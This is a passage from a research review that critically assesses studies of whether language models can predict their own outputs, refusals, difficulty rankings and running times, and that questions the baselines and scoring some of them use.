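When reasoning before answering helped, it helped more on the generic question. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a little reasoning raised the correlation with exact items by 0.19 for questions about "you" and by 0.28 for generic ones. For GPT-5.5, the gains were 0.06 and 0.26. For Claude Sonnet 5, both correlations fell slightly. Reasoning seems to help models predict what an assistant would do with an item, rather than what that specific model would do.

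### The Self-Execution Benchmark

An earlier study, *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), also showed models what they would face, but asked them to predict properties of their answers instead of rates. It tested 15 models, all since superseded, on three tasks. The best, o4-mini, averaged 73%, and only three models scored above two thirds. Guessing would score 50%, according to the paper. The question matched what was measured more closely on some tasks than on others.

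In the association task, a model listed five words associated with a target word. In a separate session, it was told that it had made such a list and was asked which of several candidate words were on it. No model got more than 63% of the candidates right, and all of them named far too many. The wording of the question encourages this error, because asking which words appeared implies that some did. The 50% baseline is also too low, because most candidates were not on the lists and a model that always answered "none" would have beaten it. If only 30% of the candidates had appeared, for example, always answering "none" would have scored 70%, higher than any model scored.

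The refusal task used about 1,000 requests, some legitimate and some that models are supposed to decline. The prediction and grading questions were worded similarly. The model predicted whether its response would provide an answer to the request, and later judged whether it had. But each model graded its own reply, so a grading error could look like a prediction error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, while the models in Gondil's refusal study, which also saw the exact request, were right 80 to 96% of the time. For nearly all the models that Ezra and colleagues tested, most errors came from predicting a refusal and then answering. Llama 3.1 405B also tended to make this error in Gondil's study.

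In the difficulty task, the model saw four exam questions with their answers and sorted them from easiest to hardest for itself. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. The prompt defined difficulty by both correctness and the number of tokens the model would use, but the scoring ranked questions by correctness first and used length only to break ties. Most pairs were tied on correctness. The four reasoning models answered 88.2% of questions correctly, so if their errors were independent, both answers were right or both were wrong in about 79% of pairs. Those pairs were scored only on which reply was longer. A model could also do well by knowing that algebra takes more words than geography, and the study has no outside predictor to test for this.

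Ezra and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't consistently better at predicting themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model by their estimate, averaged only 50%. But across all 15 models, scores had a correlation of 0.59 with general ability. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.85, so the relationship could be strong.

### Other tests from 2026

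In newer studies, models see the exact prompt and still make large errors when predicting their own behavior. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave models a problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so their combined weight is 623 pounds. They then added a note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds, one pound too low. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. Shown both versions side by side, all three models predicted that their answer would stay the same. GPT-5.5 wrote that it "would still use the relationship" stated in the problem, which is mathematically sound but not what it did in most attempts.

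In another of Zeng and colleagues' nine tasks, models predict a rate. Claude Opus 4.7 read a programming problem and estimated a 92% chance that its solution would call at least one of certain built-in functions, because it considered one of them the standard choice. It did so in only one of five attempts. That is a small sample, but if the true rate were 92%, the chance of one or fewer would be about 1 in 5,000. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

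As their overall result, the researchers measured how far each model's score exceeded that of the best constant guess. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest margin of the 18 models, at 0.147. No model could get near 1, the maximum with which the researchers compare this margin. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.702 overall and beat constant guessing by 0.108, so constant guessing scored 0.594 and perfect predictions would have beaten it by only 0.406.

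The 0.147 could also overstate how well models predict themselves. On two tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit that would change the answer, the researchers set the baseline at zero, so any score above zero counts as skill. A model that averaged 0.66 on those two tasks and did no better than constant guessing on the other seven would score 0.147 overall.

Results were more favorable in *Me, Myself, and π*, where models with no special training predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). Llama 3.3 70B did best at naming an early word of its coming reply, with 60.4% correct. A model can do most of these tasks by starting to compute its reply, so this advantage is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar finding none when models predicted rates across many situations.

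Agents can also estimate how long their work takes, a quantity for which no answer is obviously virtuous. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on tasks from 18 benchmarks. When agents forecast their running time, they mostly guessed too high, whereas people tend to guess too low (the planning fallacy). When they estimated how long a finished run had taken, they relied heavily on evidence in the transcript. Removing the time cues increased the typical error about fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. As with the records of measured rates, much of what the agents knew about themselves came from written evidence that an outsider could also have read.

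Training on the exact prompts improves predictions, but studies disagree about whether it gives a model an advantage over other models in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues improved three small open models' predictions this way. Qwen3-8B could then predict Llama-3.1-8B's behavior better than Llama could, though self-prediction had an advantage on one task when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage. After Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B were trained on claims about their own and each other's behavior, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

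*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers trained a separate channel of a model, called the observer, to answer checkable questions about what the model does as an assistant. The observer beat outside models trained on the same data, and the researchers conclude that access to the assistant's internal state probably contributed. They acknowledge that the observer may only have learned to model the assistant's visible behavior, and that training it also changed how the assistant behaved. The observer may also have done better just because it is so similar to the assistant. Comparing it with a near-copy of the model would help test this.
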